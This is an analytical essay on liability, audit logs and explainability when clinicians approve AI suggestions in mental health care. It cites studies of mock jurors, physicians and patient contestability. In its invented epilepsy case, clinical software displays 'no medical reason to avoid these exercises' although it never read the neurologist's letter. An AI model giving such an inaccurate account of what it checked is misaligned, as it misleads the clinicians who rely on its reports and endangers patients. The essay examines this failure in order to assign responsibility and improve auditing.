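In this invented case, software proposes a plan for a client with panic disorder. The plan includes fast-breathing exercises, which teach people that the sensations of panic are harmless. But the client has epilepsy, and fast breathing can trigger seizures. The clinic has a letter about this from her neurologist, but it is a scanned image that the software can't read. The therapist approves the plan, and the client has a seizure in the second session.

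If the clinic kept only the signed plan, an investigator would find the therapist's name under a dangerous treatment that looked like her own idea. An audit log would show much more:

| Log entry | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Installed a week earlier | Which other clients may have the same problem |
| Inputs | Questionnaires and session notes, but no letters | Whether the software had the facts it needed |
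| Suggestion | Eight weekly sessions with breathing exercises | What the software proposed before any edits |
| Explanation as displayed | "Frequent panic attacks. No medical reason to avoid these exercises." | What the therapist could learn from the screen |
| Time spent | Plan open for 40 seconds | Whether she had time for a careful check on that screen |
| Edits | Sessions every two weeks instead of weekly | Which parts she changed |
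| Final decision | Approved | Who let the plan take effect, and when |
| Reason for override | Blank | Why a clinician disagreed, if she did |

The log shows that the developer, the clinic and the therapist share responsibility. The developer's software reported "no medical reason" when it hadn't read the medical letters. The clinic started using the software without making sure it could read those letters. The therapist approved a physical exercise without noticing the epilepsy in the client's record. With the log, the clinic can also search for other clients with unread letters and similar plans, which it couldn't do with only the therapist's signature.

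The log should save the explanation exactly as it appeared, because a language model may write different reasons next time. Saving the inputs and model version lets an investigator add the neurologist's letter and rerun the case. If the breathing exercises disappear from the plan, the missing letter probably caused the error.

But the log can't show what the therapist was thinking. She may have spent half an hour on the client's record the evening before, so a 40-second viewing doesn't prove she was careless. If clinics used viewing times to judge staff, therapists could leave plans open while doing something else. The log would also contain sensitive information, so the clinic would need to limit who could read it.

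The log also doesn't show why a therapist approved a plan, which is a problem. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, recommend that clinicians record why they followed or overrode AI in high-stakes decisions, such as those on suicide risk, discharge or medication. They also note that under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can in some circumstances presume that a product is defective if relevant evidence is not disclosed. This gives developers a reason to keep good logs.

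### Errors that appear only across many patients

Suppose software sorts referrals to a mental health service into urgent and routine. Specialists later review all the referrals, without seeing the software's answers, and decide which were urgent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals | 100 | 50 |
| Urgent referrals the software called routine | 10 | 20 |
| Share missed | 10% | 40% |

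The software gave "no previous admissions, no recent emergency visits" as the reason for its answer on each of the 20 patients it missed in group B. This was true, and it did determine the answer. But people in group B have more trouble getting care, so their records are shorter even when they are just as ill. A nurse who reads one explanation sees an accurate reason for one patient, but can't see that the same reason leads to wrong answers about many others.

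Pooled logs can reveal the pattern if they record each patient's group and if someone independently checks the referrals that the software marked as routine. Counting overrides would not be enough, because nurses who make the same mistake as the software won't override it. The logs also need to include enough urgent referrals from each group, so small clinics would need to combine theirs. If the software missed two of only five urgent referrals in group B, the miss rate would still be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

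The explanations become useful again once auditors have found the gap. By reading all 20 together, the auditors could see that the software treats a lack of previous care as a sign of low risk.

Madeira and colleagues make the organisation that uses the software responsible for auditing it. They want evidence on false alarms and compulsory treatment as well as accuracy, because a tool that predicts slightly better but leads to more unnecessary coercion of some groups could be worse overall. The auditor's qualifications matter too. One physician in the 2025 interviews wanted the audit done by someone more knowledgeable than the doctor who had questioned the AI.

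### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If audits show that a tool works well, a clinic might wonder whether it needs explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on this question and found no consensus and no trend over time.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability. Medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, such as lithium in psychiatry. London adds that plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, until trials disproved the theory behind this. If a clinic chooses a less accurate tool because it provides explanations, patients' health may suffer.

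Critics reply that results from drug trials carry over to new hospitals more reliably than results from tests of AI. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of its images unusable. They also point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts she weighed but not which facts an unexplained model used.

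Blackman and Veerapen think clinicians can deal with these concerns if they know how developers trained and tested a tool. They compare unexplained AI with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors use guidelines as one source among several, and a court would ask whether the whole decision was reasonable. The review concludes that the arguments rule out unexplained AI that acts alone, but don't show that explanations are necessary when a clinician makes the decision.

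The comparison with guidelines is less convincing for psychiatric tools. A guideline on depression normally lists which patients it covers, so a psychiatrist can see that it excludes people with a history of mania. She can't tell from an unexplained drug ranking whether the tool factored in a patient's history of mania.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a clinician either has other knowledge to base her decision on and doesn't need the explanation, or has none and can't assess it. The therapist in the epilepsy case fits neither description. She knew enough to reject breathing exercises for someone with epilepsy, but she had overlooked one fact. If she had seen the line "medical letters not read", she would have known where to look.

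London's argument also depends on proven accuracy, which is hard to establish when clinicians disagree about the right diagnosis and most suicide-risk flags are false alarms. Many clinicians may be satisfied with good evidence where it exists. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, most participants considered evidence that AI was safe and helpful far more important than explainability. Such evidence can justify a hospital's decision to buy a tool, but a psychiatrist still has to justify using its suggestion for a particular patient.

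### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

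Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
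| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice received the lowest ratings in all three groups, but they had also given an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of rejecting the advice from the effect of the dose. In 2020, the American ratings were about 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose, whether it was standard or unusual. By 2023, the difference was about 0.4 points. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so public opinion may not have changed that much.

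Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31).

Mock jurors also judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with AI that turned out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

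When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan helped the radiologist by reducing the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

A record of the radiologist's own opinion may also help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study of 282 people in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to 53% if he had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A psychiatrist who records her own assessment first might gain similar protection, although nobody has tested this.

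About 95 of every 100 patients flagged by the hypothetical suicide-risk model described earlier would not attempt suicide in the period it covered. The danger in psychiatry is that a lawsuit would probably concern one of the other five, so jurors would hear about an unusual case and learn that the software had flagged the patient. A list of accurate risk factors beside the warning might make the psychiatrist look careless, or it might help her show why she disagreed.

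Fear of blame could affect care long before any trial. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, and legal liability was among the risks the doctors raised. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively. The survey wasn't about AI, but a psychiatrist who already worries about lawsuits may be reluctant to send home a patient the AI has flagged.

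No widely reported lawsuit, complaint or disciplinary case seems to involve AI output that a mental health clinician had approved. The best-known cases, including the Pennsylvania lawsuit, concern chatbots that talked directly to the public. Holland & Knight report that families settled five lawsuits in January 2026 over chatbots' alleged role in teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. Cases about approved output may have gone unreported, since most malpractice claims settle out of court.

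### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people may blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the designers had left out the gauge, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the equipment.

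A clinician who approves AI suggestions could be blamed for errors they could barely control. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this risk for psychologists a "liability sink". It also notes that, under the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance, psychologists remain ultimately responsible for decisions about a patient.

An explanation could make this worse. After the client's seizure, the developer might argue that the therapist saw the reasons for the plan and approved them. But she had read on the screen that there was no medical reason to avoid the exercises, which falsely reassured her. If the screen had displayed a warning that the software hadn't read the medical letters, it would be much fairer to blame her for not opening them.

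Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that compares two identical accidents in which only one of the doctors had an explanation. If that doctor is more accountable than the other, explanations must matter to accountability. The epilepsy case suggests that she is more accountable only if the explanation gave her a realistic chance to find the mistake. One way to test whether an explanation gives that chance would be to show the same screen to 20 other therapists. If 15 of them approved the plan, as most doctors did with the faulty draft replies, disciplining one therapist would not fix the main problem.

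Madeira and colleagues compare several ways to assign liability. One partly protects clinicians who reasonably follow a validated system, which could encourage them to follow it too readily. Another treats AI as an ordinary tool and leaves the clinician fully liable, even if her employer makes her use it. A third compensates patients from a common fund without requiring proof of fault, but may give developers less reason to prevent mistakes. Madeira and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. Their proposal is not settled law, but it fits the epilepsy case well because the developer, the clinic and the therapist could each have prevented the seizure.

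Requiring clinicians to approve more AI activity would not necessarily give them more control. Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have limited how far clinicians could rely on AI in psychotherapy. Opponents had argued that the bill would make clinicians repeatedly sign off on even routine AI activity. Extra signatures mainly make a therapist easier to blame if she has no time to check what she signs.

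### What patients can see and dispute

If the therapist had shown the client with epilepsy the line saying she had no medical reason to avoid the exercises, she could have said at once that it was wrong. Patients can check some facts better than their clinicians can, but they have to see them before treatment starts.

Researchers have paid less attention to patient autonomy than to explainability. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers. About a third were mainly about transparency and explainability, and fewer than one in ten were mainly about patient autonomy.

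Patients may not know that AI contributed to their care. Sheppard reports that some US states require health care providers to tell patients when they use AI. Madeira and colleagues recommend telling patients whenever its use matters to their consent, trust or understanding of their care. But a general notice that "this clinic uses AI" wouldn't have helped the client, who needed to see the software's assumptions about her health.

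The physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted AI tools to help them explain their decisions to patients. For example, a diagram could show how a patient's condition had changed, along with the recommendation and the likely results of other treatments. The physicians also thought documenting these conversations could protect them from lawsuits. The same record could help a patient show that she had raised a concern, but only if it includes what she said.

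A patient can object to her clinician, ask for a second opinion, request a correction to her record, or complain to the clinic or a licensing board. The audit log should also record the patient's objection, who answered it and what changed.

Psychiatric patients may find it especially hard to be believed. Madeira and colleagues warn that a clinician could discount a patient's report of worsening suicidal thoughts because software rates his risk as low. An explanation could help him if it shows that the rating used only old records. But a long list of reassuring factors could make the rating seem more reliable than his account.

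The closest test of a tool for making objections comes from welfare services. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors mainly wanted information about procedures and a way to explore the system's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel.

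Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could reveal grounds for challenging a decision and help counsellors talk to their clients, but that human help remained crucial. These findings show what counsellors need, but not whether explanations would lead agencies to reverse more wrong decisions.

In that setting, a counsellor helps the client challenge the agency's decision. A psychiatric patient may have to take her objection to the same clinician who approved the suggestion. A clinic could instead let a patient advocate see the relevant part of the log and ask a second clinician to review the decision.
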